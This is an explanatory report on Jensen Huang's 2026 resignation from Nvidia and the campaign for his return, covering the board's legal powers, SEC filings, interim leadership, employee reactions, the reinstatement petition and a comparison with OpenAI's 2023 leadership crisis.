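Hours after the Times' report, The Wall Street Journal reported that the board was preparing to push Huang out. A separate source told Reuters that the directors were meeting that day, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia board reportedly preparing to oust Jensen Huang after second affair report* (2026). They met remotely until late that night. Bloomberg reported that Huang "was given no choice but to resign". A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that he had lost his usual drive and had started saying "whatever" and "I don't care". The board accepted his resignation that night and Nvidia announced it the next morning, so accounts give both 11 and 12 November as the date.

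The directors had been willing to keep Huang after learning about Alice Huang. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told CNBC that the alleged relationship with a subordinate made it much harder for the directors to keep him, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia board considers removing CEO Jensen Huang, Financial Times reports* (2026). A chief executive influences his subordinates' pay and promotion, so a subordinate may not feel free to refuse him, other employees may suspect favouritism, and the company can face legal claims.

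The second report also suggested that Huang had not told the whole story three days earlier. It is not publicly known whether he had told the directors about Powell before the Times did. If he had not, they had just vouched for him while he was still withholding information from them.

### What the board could and could not do

Nvidia is based in California but incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs its internal affairs. The state's General Corporation Law puts the board in charge of the company and leaves the choice of officers, including the chief executive, to the bylaws and the board. Nvidia's bylaws let a majority of the directors in office remove an officer at any time, with or without cause. The board had eleven members, including Huang, so any six of the other ten could remove him as chief executive without his agreement. A dismissed officer may have a claim for money under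 their contract but has no right to keep the job.

If Huang had refused to resign, the board could have dismissed him as chief executive that night, but it could not have removed him as a director. Shareholders elect the directors, and under Delaware law only shareholders or, in rare cases, a court can remove one. Huang would have kept his vote on the board and his right to see company information until shareholders removed him or his term ended. Instead, he resigned from all his positions at once, including his board seat.

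A resignation is formally the officer's own decision, unlike a dismissal, which the board makes. In Delaware a director's resignation takes effect on delivery unless it sets a later date or condition, and the board does not normally have to approve it. When Jones told investors that the board had "unanimously accepted" the resignation, he mostly meant that no director had wanted to ask Huang to stay. A resignation also spares both sides an argument about whether there were grounds for dismissal.

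Nvidia's documents support the word "resigned", which would be accurate even if Huang left because the directors were about to dismiss him. Journalists wrote "ousted" because they usually care more about who made the decision. Deccan Chronicle ran Bloomberg's story under the headline *Nvidia Ousts Huang Amid Affairs With 2 Women* (2026), while The Straits Times wrote more cautiously that the board had "apparently ousted" him. The evidence for "ousted" comes from anonymous accounts of the meeting, though several news organisations independently reported the board's intentions and the timing fits. Nvidia has not disclosed any vote to dismiss him.

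### The terms of the resignation

US-listed companies must report certain events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, within four business days. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed on 12 November, reported that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and board member, effective immediately. It gave no reason and did not mention severance pay, his shares or any continuing role. Bloomberg reported that his association with the company had ended completely.

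The press release was no more informative, though NVIDIA thanked Huang in it for his "immeasurable contributions". Departing founders often supply a quotation, but *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026) noted that the release contained none from Huang.

When the director Ellen Ochoa left the board in July 2025, Nvidia (2025) told the SEC that she had resigned for personal reasons and not because of any disagreement with the company. Its filing on Huang's resignation includes no such statement. The SEC requires an explanation only when a director leaves over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, or when shareholders remove a director for cause. Nvidia's silence therefore suggests that it did not believe Huang left over such a disagreement.

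The SEC's rules also require a company to report a significant new pay agreement with its chief executive. Nvidia reported none in this filing, so it had probably not agreed a severance package with Huang by 12 November. He also stood to lose his cash award for the fiscal year. Under a plan adopted in March, Nvidia ties executives' cash awards to revenue and pays them only to executives who are still employed on the payment date, according to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Huang left more than two months before the fiscal year ended. He kept the shares he already owned, but Nvidia did not say what would happen to any stock awards he had not yet earned.

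### Conduct rules, disclosure and candour

Nvidia's code of conduct covers personal relationships, conflicts of interest and respect at work, and Huang helped write it, according to Outlook India's *Jensen Huang, Nvidia Code Of Conduct And CEO's Apology Explained* (2026). The reported relationship with Powell falls under personal relationships and possibly conflicts of interest.

Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang raises a conflict of interest even if she had no link to Chinese intelligence. Companies generally want employees to declare a private tie to a customer so that someone else can make decisions about that customer. If Jensen Huang's testimony about the no-sell decision is accurate, others made that decision without him. But as long as he denied the relationship, nobody at Nvidia had a reason to keep him out of other decisions about Megaspeed.

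The heading of respect at work matters because of separate allegations that Huang routinely humiliated and verbally abused employees, which The Times reported, according to The Korea Daily. Anonymous sources said that human resources had received repeated complaints, which the company ignored or settled with nondisclosure agreements. Michael Winston, a vice president who joined in 2004 to oversee human resources, left after two months and prepared a lawsuit alleging that Nvidia had fired him for opposing the abuse, but the two sides settled. It is unclear whether any of this influenced the directors in November. Several of them were already on the board in 2004, so if Winston's complaint reached them then, they had tolerated Huang's manner for more than 20 years.

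Nvidia also has disclosure duties to its investors. The class action that Rosen Law Firm announced on 9 November accuses Huang and Nvidia of failing to tell shareholders about his links to a suspected spy. US securities law does not require companies to disclose everything investors would like to know, and an executive's private life is often none of their business. But a company can be liable if it knowingly or recklessly makes a misleading statement about something important to investors. Nvidia's assurance in October that Huang's dealings with Alice Huang were "not unusual or unexpected" is an obvious target for the plaintiffs. Huang knew about the affair, and the plaintiffs could argue that his knowledge legally counts as Nvidia's.

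Jones explained the directors' decision to employees at an all-hands meeting on 18 November, a week after the resignation. He said that accepting it had not been easy. The Korea Daily paraphrased him as saying it had become inevitable because Huang's personal conduct and "lack of candor" did not fit the company's values and code. Wired's sources said the directors' main reason was Huang's repeated dishonesty rather than the affair.

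This explanation fits the year of denials that both the Times and Bloomberg described. It also suits the directors, because it presents them as deceived by Huang rather than slow to act. According to Bloomberg, they were reluctant even to comment on the early reports. They announced an investigation two days after the Financial Times called the relationship romantic, and met about Huang's future on the day the Times reported a second relationship. Publicity may have influenced them as much as his lack of candour did.

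### The objection that Huang had no due process

The organisers of Stand with Jensen, the petition to bring Huang back, wrote in an open letter that he "was removed without meaningful due process". They said they had seen no evidence that the woman at the centre of the controversy was a spy.

In American law, due process is mainly a limit on governments. A private company's board does not owe a hearing to an officer whom it can dismiss without cause, and Huang formally resigned. The organisers' complaint is better understood as being about fairness and good judgment. The independent directors hired investigators on 10 November and parted with Huang the next day, when the investigators could hardly have started work. If the directors thought the facts needed an investigation, they could have suspended him or put him on leave until they had the results.

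The strength of the complaint depends on why [the chief executive] left. He had admitted the affair with [Person A], so the board did not need an investigator to establish it. If he lied to the directors, as [the magazine]'s sources say, they could judge that from what he had told them. The relationship with [Person B] is harder to establish because the public evidence was a newspaper report based on anonymous sources. He may have confirmed or denied it at the meeting, but neither he nor the board has published an account of what he said there. The lack of evidence of spying matters only if the directors relied on that claim, and [Person C] did not give it as a reason.

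Jones's remarks to employees are the closest the board has come to a reply. Jones implied that the directors could act before the investigation finished because it concerned national security, while their decision concerned Huang's conduct and honesty. That is a reasonable answer, but the board did not make this distinction publicly when it announced his resignation, and employees who read only the company's statements that week could not have known why he left.

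## Interim leadership and the first all-hands meeting

Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, ran Nvidia for the 11 days between Huang's resignation and his return. *What we know about Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim CEO* (Scribner, 2026) reported that she would serve until the board named a permanent replacement. The board instead reinstated Huang, and Kress went back to her old post. *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress speaks up about recent leadership tumult* (Estrada, 2026) reported that she later told a UBS conference it had been "a very interesting couple of weeks".

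### Kress's two jobs

Kress, 59, had worked in finance for 25 years before she joined Nvidia in 2013 (Bonifacic, *Who is Collette Kress, NVIDIA's interim CEO?*, 2026), and had held senior posts at Microsoft and Cisco. Unlike Huang, she had not made her career in engineering, so other executives reassured staff about future chips.

Kress had also been one of the few people at Nvidia willing to argue with Huang about money. Two people familiar with the matter said she had pushed back as he committed the company to more multibillion-dollar AI investments, according to Reuters' *Colette Kress, The CFO Who Challenged Huang's Bets, is Nvidia's Interim CEO* (2026). They called her an important counterweight to a chief executive whose success had given him a great deal of freedom.

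Kress kept her finance job while serving as interim chief executive, according to Kanchwala's *'An Extraordinarily Difficult Period'*, which cites Nvidia's regulatory filing. US law requires a listed company's chief executive and finance chief each to certify the quarterly accounts, which normally makes two people personally answerable for them. Kress would have had to certify any accounts filed during the 11-day interim period in both roles, with no obvious second person to share that responsibility. Companies often accept this arrangement for a short time, and the alternative was to appoint a second interim executive in the middle of a crisis.

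An interim CEO normally has the same legal powers as a permanent one unless the board limits them. But Kress was not a director, and the board could replace her as easily as it could have dismissed Huang. The directors also kept the power to choose his successor.

Kress kept to Huang's strategy. On the earnings call of 17 November she said it was "business as usual at Nvidia" and raised the growth forecast for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 from 70% to 75%, according to AFP's *Nvidia board will not reinstate Jensen Huang as chief*. The new forecast is weak evidence of her authority as chief executive, since she would probably have presented it as finance chief anyway.

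The day before the call, the Commerce Department announced a change that would stop cloud companies from renting Nvidia's chips to Chinese customers. According to Lake (2026), in *Nvidia staff wait 6 days for an all-hands after Jensen Huang's exit*, the news site Semafor had also reported that Nvidia could be drawn into several Justice Department investigations, including an antitrust inquiry into Nvidia itself.

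### The other senior executives

Nvidia had no obvious successor to Huang, but Ian Buck, who leads the data-centre division, came closest. The Korea Daily's *Nvidia — First All-Hands Meeting Confirms Post-Jensen Huang Strategy* (2026) describes him as a frequently mentioned candidate for chief executive. If Buck wanted the job, he had to show he was suited to it while working for Kress.

[General counsel] was in an awkward position because he had reportedly confronted [former chief executive] about the affair and now had to prepare for questioning by Congress about [company]'s dealings with [business partner]. [Vice president], with whom [former chief executive] had reportedly had a second affair, was on leave by early December, according to [source]. It is unclear when her leave began or whose idea it was.

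### Six days without a meeting

Employees first heard from their new leaders in two emails, which later became public. Jones announced the resignation and Kress's appointment, and said the board had full confidence in her. Kress then thanked staff, whom she called Nvidia's "greatest strength", and invited them to a meeting at 9 am Pacific time on 18 November. Neither mentioned the allegations about Huang, according to Kanchwala.

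The meeting was six days away. Several communications experts told Lake that this was too long to leave a shaken workforce waiting, and one said Kress should have spoken to staff sooner, even without every answer. Huang's supporters campaigned publicly throughout the delay, and a few hours before the earnings call he said he was ready to come back. Jones ruled out his return on the call, so Nvidia told Wall Street analysts before it told employees face to face.

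The date probably had a practical reason. Nvidia published its quarterly results on 17 November, and many employees own its shares, so executives who discussed the business with them earlier would have had to avoid the unpublished figures. But Kress could have held a short meeting about Huang's departure on 12 or 13 November and discussed the business later.

### The meeting of 18 November

Most of what is public about the meeting comes from a video of the livestream, which The New York Times reviewed. The Korea Daily, in English, and the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), in *英伟达全员大会细节曝光* (2026), summarised the Times article. The two summaries agree on the main points, but both are second-hand and went through translation, so the speakers' exact words are less certain than the topics they discussed.

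Kress hosted the nearly hour-long meeting at the Santa Clara headquarters. She said that Nvidia's ambitions, its passion for innovation and its commitments to customers, partners and shareholders would not change. She also praised employees and pointed to the results published the day before, according to Hindustan Times' *‘We’ve got this’* (2026). Kress had already used the phrase "we've got this" with analysts, as Hinchliffe reported in *Colette Kress on first Nvidia earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026).

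Other executives then spoke about different parts of the business. Buck said that plans to design and manufacture the next generations of AI chips were unaffected and the existing team knew how to carry them out. Dwight Diercks, a senior vice president of engineering, said Nvidia would keep supporting open models, which developers can download and run themselves. It would also complete its $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share such models, and use the technology in robots and self-driving cars. Staff also heard that Nvidia would continue to work closely with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips.

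The Hugging Face purchase is the most interesting item because Kress has a reputation for resisting large investments. An interim CEO with doubts about the deal might have paused it until a permanent chief arrived. Kress may have supported the purchase, or she may have judged that a pause would do more harm, by alarming staff and investors, than going ahead.

Chris Malachowsky, who co-founded Nvidia with Huang, gave the most personal speech and choked up during it. He recalled that the founders had agreed on a few values at the start, including high standards, honesty, innovation and candid communication. According to The Korea Daily, he said Huang had violated the first of them. In 凤凰网's milder version, he was deeply troubled that recent events had breached the company's core standards. In either version, a colleague of more than 30 years was telling staff that the problem was Huang's conduct,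 not the press coverage of it. Employees would have found that harder to dismiss than the same message from an outside director.

Jones, who attributed Huang's departure to his conduct and "lack of candor", told staff again that Huang would not return as chief executive. He said Huang had contributed enormously to Nvidia and that their long friendship had made the decision especially hard. He said the board was searching for a permanent chief executive and there were good candidates, but that it was unrealistic to look for another Jensen Huang.

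Staff seem to have learned little about the internal investigation. Neither summary of the video mentions anyone telling employees what the investigators had found or when they would report. 凤凰网 mentions the investigation only as background.

Neither summary describes a question from an employee, so it is unclear whether staff could ask any. 凤凰网 reports that executives responded to worries about the business, but they could have prepared those answers in advance.

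Kress also offered staff higher pay and earlier stock awards, according to *Nvidia promises employee pay raises, equity before December to quell unrest* (Freedman, 2026), which was published within about an hour of the meeting's end. Neither summary of the video includes the offer. The Straits Times later cited one unnamed person who said Nvidia had promised to bring a round of stock awards forward from March 2027 to December. The promise of earlier stock is therefore better supported than the promise of higher pay.

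Kress ended by describing a University of Florida football game where tens of thousands of fans sang together, and she urged employees to show the same unity. They applauded, and Tom Petty's "I Won't Back Down", which Florida fans sing at home games, played over the speakers.

### What employees thought of Huang's departure

Nobody has published a survey of the views of Nvidia's more than 40,000 employees, and most of the evidence comes from people who chose to speak up.

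In the first days, the visible reaction strongly favoured Huang. An Associated Press photograph published with AFP's timeline shows flowers outside the headquarters on 12 November, but the caption does not say who left them, and it could have been a passer-by. *NVIDIA Staff Rally For Jensen's Return In Internal Post Topping 1,600 Comments* (Lilly, 2026) reports that by 13 November employees had posted more than 1,600 comments in an internal suggestion box urging his return. This is better evidence, because outsiders would not normally have access to the system. But even if nobody commented twice, only about 4% of the workforce took part.

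A week later, Hindustan Times' *Colette Kress's leadership under strain as 10,000 'employees' seek Jensen Huang's return* (2026) gave a much larger number, and sensibly put "employees" in quotation marks. Harrison Dupré's *Jensen Huang Was Reportedly Fixated on Humiliation* (2026) reported that thousands of staff had signed the petition for his reinstatement. If 10,000 employees did want him back, they would be up to a quarter of the workforce, a large share for a workplace campaign, but the views of the rest would still be unknown.

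Some supporters publicly explained their support. Nik Spirin, an AI engineer at Nvidia, called Huang the soul and the brain of the company. An anonymous X user who claimed to work there wrote that Huang had probably saved them from a lifetime of debt and that ousting him was "financial suicide". The user had never spoken to Huang and had passed him at headquarters only once. This kind of loyalty rests largely on employees' gains from the shares, and employees can feel it while knowing little about how Huang treated the people who worked closely with him.

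According to Harrison Dupré, some of the people who told the Times that Huang abused staff said he had threatened to rip off one employee's arms and beat them to death with them. Some at Nvidia compared their attachment to him to Stockholm syndrome, in which captives come to feel loyal to their captors. If that comparison is fair, his colleagues' support is not good evidence that he treated them well.

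Other employees had political objections. Three current and former employees told the Times that Huang's closeness to Trump and his position on AI safety evaluations had alienated some staff over the previous year, according to 凤凰网. Some employees were looking forward to an Nvidia without him.

Huang's supporters were more willing to give their names than his critics were, so the public evidence probably makes him look more popular inside the company than he was. Criticising a popular founder who might return was riskier than praising him, and could have ended a career. However, reporters look for insiders with complaints, so the anonymous accounts may overstate the opposition to him. The evidence shows that Nvidia's staff were divided and that Huang had thousands of supporters among them, but not that he had a majority.

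### Morale after Huang's return

On 23 November employees clapped and chanted Huang's name as he walked back into headquarters, and one woman hugged him. *Jensen Huang returns to applause from employees at Nvidia HQ* (Freedman, 2026) reports that others were unhappy, and that at least one reportedly called his reinstatement "the worst outcome". The Straits Times reported that some staff quietly wondered whether the company had staged the welcome or encouraged people to attend. Nobody has produced evidence that it did, and a conference audience in Washington also cheered Huang when he turned up unannounced on 2 December. Employees had also applauded Kress five days before Huang's return, so applause at company events is a poor measure of what they wanted.

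By early December the mood had darkened. People familiar with the situation told Bloomberg that employees feared the scandal was far from over and were following Huang's testimony to Congress out of their managers' sight. Some were upset that they had lost wealth, as the shares were still more than 30% below their peak. Powell's absence unsettled some workers, particularly women, who saw Huang come back to a hero's welcome while she seemed to have disappeared. By then Huang had admitted to an affair with her, according to The Straits Times.

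On 2 December, Teter privately told lawmakers that he was very concerned about Huang's reinstatement. He had more access to the facts than almost anyone else at Nvidia, so his concern deserves more weight than the cheers in the lobby.

Managers worried about resignations and checked on their direct reports, while rivals tried to recruit Nvidia's staff. The company also began giving some employees one-time stock grants that would vest fully after two years, an unusually short period for such awards. The Straits Times did not report a wave of departures, and its sources saw no obvious effect on productivity, although one employee admitted that they had, for the first time, checked the share price during the working day.

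## The petition to bring Huang back

Stand with Jensen was an online petition and open letter to Nvidia's board, open to anyone. It began circulating on social media on Friday 13 November, the day after Nvidia announced Huang's resignation, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an MIT Technology Review article. The petition was separate from the internal "suggestion box" post where staff had asked for his return, although Slashdot's *Nvidia Employees Petition For Jensen Huang's Return* (2026) also called that post a petition.

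### The organisers and their demands

The organisers did not give their names, so outsiders cannot tell how many of them work at Nvidia or how much of its stock they own. On the campaign's website they called it an independent initiative by current and former Nvidia employees, partners and shareholders, and said that neither Nvidia nor Huang had endorsed it, according to Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia’s board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026). One organiser told Business Insider that the campaign did not treat the spying allegations as proven or presume what the investigation would find, as Pearl (2026) reported in *There’s a Burgeoning ‘Stand With Jensen’ Movement*.

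The organisers' main demand was that the board "bring Jensen back while an independent investigation establishes the facts". They also offered the board an alternative, which news reports word differently. The Straits Times reported that they wanted Huang back while the investigation proceeded or until there was "compelling evidence" that his departure was in the company's best interests. Evertiq and The New Indian Express' *Over 132,000 sign petition demanding Jensen Huang’s reinstatement at NVIDIA* (2026) both have "unless" instead of "until".

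In the "until" version, Huang returns first and the board makes its case against him later. In the "unless" version, the board could keep him out by publishing a good enough case. The organiser who spoke to Business Insider wanted "a clear, evidence-based explanation" that removing him was best for Nvidia, which fits "unless" better. Both versions put the burden of proof on the board rather than on those who want him back.

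The organisers also asked the board to disclose the scope, independence and expected timeline of the investigation, to let Huang respond before it made a final decision, and to explain its concerns and evidence publicly. These demands are easier to defend than reinstatement, and the board could have met all of them without reinstating him.

### How many people signed

The petition gained signatures fastest at the start, and growth had slowed by Monday. Fathima Zahra H's *Elon Musk and over 43,000 sign open letter seeking Jensen Huang’s return* gave one of the earliest figures. The New York Times put the total at just under 100,000 on Saturday morning, and TechCrunch put it above 115,000 that afternoon, according to Inquisitr's *Huang return petition counts Musk among 115,000-plus signers, TechCrunch reports* (2026). Lilly's *Call It A Comeback?* (2026) reported more than 179,000 on Monday.

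| Date (2026) | Signatures | Current Nvidia employees | Shareholders | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 14 November | Over 43,000 | – | – | Fathima Zahra H |
| 14 November, morning | Just under 100,000 | – | – | Inquisitr |
| 14 November, afternoon | Over 115,000 | 5,965 | 63,063 | Inquisitr |
| 15 November, early morning in India | 133,326 | 6,667 | 72,265 | The New Indian Express |
| 15 November, afternoon in New York | 154,671 | Over 7,000 | 81,893 | Pearl |
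| 16 November | Over 179,000 | – | – | Lilly |

Other reports from 16 November gave figures close to Lilly's. TechRadar's *'Jensen deserves due process, not mob justice'* reported 175,000 signatures, and EconoTimes' *Campaign Calls for Jensen Huang’s Return as Nvidia CEO After Resignation* (2026) cited a Reuters count of more than 178,000.

The New Indian Express published the fullest breakdown of the 133,326 signatories. 54% described themselves as shareholders, 5% as current employees and 1% as former employees, while the remaining 40% were other supporters. The four groups add up exactly to the total, so the website seems to have put each person in only one. Many Nvidia employees own shares, and some may have signed as shareholders.

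By the evening of 15 November more than 7,500 people had signed as current employees. The campaign estimated this at about 18% of Nvidia's roughly 42,000 staff. If the 10,000 "employees" in the Hindustan Times headline of 20 November came from the same counter, the share had risen to about 24%.

All these figures depend on what people typed into a web form, and the site stated that it had not verified anyone's affiliation or job title. Business Insider found a "Tim Cruise, Hollywood actor" and a "Xi Jingping" among the names, according to Pearl. The campaign said it was removing fake signatures with AI and human moderators and working on a way to confirm that people who signed as Nvidia employees worked there.

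Joke names are the easiest fake signatures to catch. A stranger who gave an ordinary name and ticked the box for employees would have been much harder to spot, as would someone who signed twice. The count is decent evidence that a very large number of people wanted Huang back, since about 90,000 signatures would remain even if half were false. It is much weaker evidence of what Nvidia's staff wanted, because a few thousand false entries would be enough to change that result.

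### Prominent supporters and their interests

The best-known signatory was Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. On 13 November he wrote on X that he was signing a petition. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk backs petition seeking Jensen Huang's Nvidia return* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk signs petition to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO* noted that it was unclear which petition he meant. The next day the campaign posted its own letter and said it was the one he had signed.

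Musk gave a commercial reason for his support. He wrote that Huang had run Nvidia's supply chain brilliantly, but that "many of those deals were a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract", and that Nvidia would lose at least some of them without him. Pearl thought Musk feared losing scarce resources that Huang had promised him. Evertiq thought he meant Nvidia's deals with its suppliers, which is closer to what he wrote. Either way, Musk had an interest in Huang's return, because his AI company, xAI, builds on Nvidia's systems and would suffer if Nvidia could make fewer of them.

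It is hard to check how much depended on informal agreements, but a great deal of Nvidia's supply was probably under contract. The company reported $390 billion in supply commitments that quarter, and companies do not normally report informal agreements as commitments. Musk may still have been right about some important deals, particularly promises of priority when parts are short.

Other signatories who run technology companies include Tim Sweeney of the game developer Epic Games, Tobias Lütke of the online shopping platform Shopify, Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit and Garry Tan of Y Combinator, which funds and advises startups. Steve Chen, a co-founder of YouTube, and Travis Kalanick, a co-founder of Uber, also signed. Kalanick wrote that Huang had erred but had done nothing serious enough to separate him from his company.

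AI startups had a reason to prefer Huang to his interim replacement, Colette Kress. Under Huang, Nvidia financed so many startups and data centres that people called it "the central bank of AI", according to The Straits Times' *Musk, Uber co-founder join call for Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia* (2026). Kress had reportedly argued with him about the size of those investments, so founders who hoped for Nvidia's money, and investors who had already backed such founders, could reasonably expect less of it from her.

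Many of the petition's supporters also favoured open models. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review identified a significant group of them as senior people from Hugging Face and the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital. Huang had become a leading defender of open models in Washington, where critics worry that they lack safeguards and that the strongest ones are Chinese. Supporters of open models say it would be bad for everyone else if a few large companies controlled AI. Many are also venture capitalists, who profit when startups can build on cheap models.

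Hugging Face had a more direct interest, because Nvidia was buying it. When its executives signed, Nvidia had not yet told staff that it would complete the purchase. They may well have signed out of conviction, but they also had a lot to lose if a new chief executive cancelled the deal.

On 13 November two investors whose firms own Nvidia shares, Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital and Gavin Baker of Atreides Management, wrote a separate, more cautious letter to the board. They asked the directors not to rush to replace Huang and to keep "all options on the table", including his return. Baker also signed the petition, but the letter did not demand reinstatement, and the board could have met its requests by taking more time to decide.

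### The petition's arguments

The organisers wrote that accountability "requires evidence, a fair hearing, and a reasoned decision". The board had no legal duty to give Huang a hearing, but fairness may still have called for one. If the directors decided too quickly, they could have heard him properly and decided again without reinstating him. Reinstatement would put Huang in charge of many of the people whom investigators needed to question, and some of them might be reluctant to criticise the man who decided their pay.

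One reply to this objection is that independent directors and outside lawyers were running the investigation, so Huang would not have controlled it. Another is that a chief executive who is kept out for months and then cleared cannot go back and make the decisions he missed. The demands that news organisations reported from the letter did not include the compromise of putting him on leave.

The organisers also wrote that "suspicion or association alone" was not enough to end Huang's leadership, and that nobody had shown them evidence that Alice Huang was a spy. Suspicion or association alone is not enough in a criminal court, but employers and governments often use a lower standard for people who handle sensitive information. When US officials decide who may see classified material, for example, they resolve doubts in favour of national security. The evidence about Alice Huang was classified,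 so Nvidia's directors could not have published it even if they had seen it.

A more basic problem is that spying was not among the reasons Jones later gave employees. The organisers could not have known this when they wrote the letter, because Nvidia had announced the resignation without explanation. Their demand for a public explanation was therefore their strongest point. Jones's remarks partly met it, though he made them at a staff meeting.

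Some critics thought the affair Huang had admitted was reason enough to remove him. According to Pearl, commentators argued that it had destroyed his credibility on chip sales to China. This argument does not depend on Alice Huang being a spy, because Jensen Huang had been advising the president on technology and lobbying for sales to China while hiding a relationship with a Chinese executive at one of Nvidia's customers. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said on 15 November that Nvidia should look outside the company for its next chief.

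Employees who opposed his return were more concerned about fairness to everyone else. Landymore (2026), in a very hostile article for the news site Futurism, collected comments that Wired had found on an internal Nvidia platform. One employee was unsure about working somewhere that did not take such affairs "extremely seriously". If Huang came back, another wrote, "I'm not doing any HR trainings ever again". Jason Sequeira, an engineering leader, wrote publicly that some colleagues thought Huang's contributions had earned him another chance, while others feared the precedent of making exceptions for powerful leaders. He said he had no clear answer.

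Kalanick and these employees mostly agreed about the facts but disagreed about how serious the facts were. An investigation could not have settled that disagreement.

Supporters also argued that Huang was irreplaceable and that losing him would set the United States back in the AI race, according to Inquisitr. The first claim could not be tested in less than two weeks. The second depends partly on whether Nvidia under Huang had kept its best chips out of China. Research that Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, published on 12 November suggested that Chinese AI companies had far more access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips than earlier estimates implied, according to Newsroom America. If DePue is right, America's main rival also gained a great deal while Huang led Nvidia, whether or not Huang knew about it.

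### What leverage the petition had

The petition was not binding. Nvidia's directors answer to shareholders, who have one vote per share, and signing the petition did not count as a vote or call a shareholder meeting. The 81,893 people who had signed as shareholders by 15 November may have owned little of the company. If each held 1,000 shares, together they would have had about 0.3% of the total, and a single large fund could easily have outvoted them.

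The petition could still influence the board indirectly. It showed directors that removing Huang was unpopular with many small investors, and it gave journalists a rising signature count to report every day. It also made it easier for prominent people to support him, because many others already had. Huang cited the support he had received when he offered to return. But the board refused four days after the petition opened, and reversed itself only after President Trump intervened. The petition was clearly not enough by itself, and it is difficult to tell how much it helped.

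Employees could have applied more pressure by resigning, but the reported demands came with no threat to do so. At least one engineer did leave, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia engineer leaves company over lack of transparency around Jensen Huang’s exit*, but one resignation among about 42,000 employees puts no pressure on a board.

### The comparison with OpenAI

Huamani and Madhani compared the episode to OpenAI's removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but within five days he had agreed to return. Both boards gave similar reasons and backed down within two weeks, but OpenAI's staff had far more power than the people who signed Stand with Jensen.

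On 20 November 2023 OpenAI employees published a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. About 500 people had signed when the letter became public, and the number soon passed 700 out of about 770 employees. More than 90% of the staff had then signed, compared with the 18% that Stand with Jensen claimed. OpenAI also knew who had signed, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to remove Altman.

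The threat was credible because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had said it had jobs for all of them. OpenAI's value lay mostly in its researchers and engineers, and the directors risked losing almost all its staff. Employees also had money at stake because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares. At Nvidia, no company was offering to hire 42,000 people, and employees who left would have given up stock that had not yet vested.

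Most of the directors who had removed Altman left OpenAI's board as part of the deal, while the ten directors who had accepted Huang's resignation were still in place when they reinstated him. OpenAI's new board hired a law firm to review what had happened. Altman was back at work during the review, and Stand with Jensen later proposed a similar arrangement for Huang. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had found Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

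## Whether Huang was seeking to return

News reports between 12 and 17 November seemed to disagree about a comeback, but they covered different people's plans. On Sunday 15 November the Financial Times, writing about Huang and his allies, reported that he was considering a return. On Monday CNBC, writing about Nvidia's directors, reported that the board was not considering one.

### The Financial Times report

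Deccan Chronicle's *Jensen Huang Reportedly Weighs Return as Nvidia CEO* (2026), a Reuters summary of the Financial Times article, reports that people familiar with the matter said Huang was considering a return and had discussed it with confidants. One unnamed ally described a "war room" of Silicon Valley executives who would lobby for him and look for support in the White House. The ally said Huang supported these efforts.

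The first claim is modest, since most founders who had just lost a company after 33 years would at least talk to friends about getting it back. It does not fit well with the account of the person who told Bloomberg that Huang had lost his drive before he resigned and that he kept saying "I don't care". But support for the petition, which opened on 13 November, may have changed his mood.

The second claim needs more caution because it came from one ally who was lobbying for Huang's return, which is easier if people believe he wants the job. The ally also told the newspaper that "Everyone that matters in tech outside the frontier labs loves Jensen". That was too simple even about the labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Elon Musk, who runs one of them, had backed the petition. Sam Altman of OpenAI called Huang a longtime hero but said he did not know enough to judge whether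 Huang should come back, according to Raw Story's *Nvidia torpedoes Trump-backed push to bring back ex-CEO embroiled in spy scandal* (2026).

Landymore (2026), in *Jensen Huang Is Trying to Seize Back Control of Nvidia*, reported that others involved in the lobbying were less confident and admitted it would be hard to succeed. One of them told the Financial Times that "Having an affair with a subordinate is a fireable offense". People who only wanted to make a comeback look inevitable would be unlikely to have volunteered that, so the lobbying was probably real, whatever Huang's part in it.

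The closest thing to a denial came from the organisers of Stand with Jensen, who said Huang had not endorsed their petition. In the Reuters version, the ally was talking about the private lobbying, which Huang could have welcomed without endorsing a petition run by strangers. Open Magazine's *Jensen Huang Discusses Possible Return as Nvidia CEO* blurred the two by writing that "the campaign" had his support and then using the same word for the public effort that Musk had joined.

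The board's on-the-record answer to the Financial Times was about the search for a successor. A few days earlier, the newspaper had reported that the directors had approached Rene Haas, the head of the British chip designer Arm, who had once worked at Nvidia for about seven years. The board replied that it was still choosing a search firm and had not formally engaged with any candidate. "Any speculation regarding individual candidates, whether internal or external, is premature," it said, according to Open Magazine. That answer is compatible with an informal approach to Haas and with a later decision to bring Huang back, since the directors had not excluded anyone by name.

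### Where the report about the board came from

CNBC appears to have been the first to report that the board was not considering Huang, judging by a short Reuters item carried on The Korea Times' website, *Nvidia board not considering bringing Jensen Huang back as CEO, CNBC reports* (2026). The item is timestamped 1:10 pm in New York on 16 November. Reuters credited the news to CNBC, which had cited one person familiar with the matter, and offered no source of its own.

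By that evening Reuters had found three people who said the same thing, and it rewrote the story around their accounts. The Korea Times' *Nvidia rules out Huang comeback as campaign for his return grows* (2026) is the later version of the same item. It kept the original publication time, so anyone who sees only this version could conclude that Reuters broke the story at 1:10 pm.

The other candidate is The Washington Post, which also quoted an anonymous person on 16 November. Raw Story had picked up the quotation by 2:52 pm. The Post may have published at about the same time as CNBC, but Reuters credited CNBC, and wire services usually credit the outlet they saw first.

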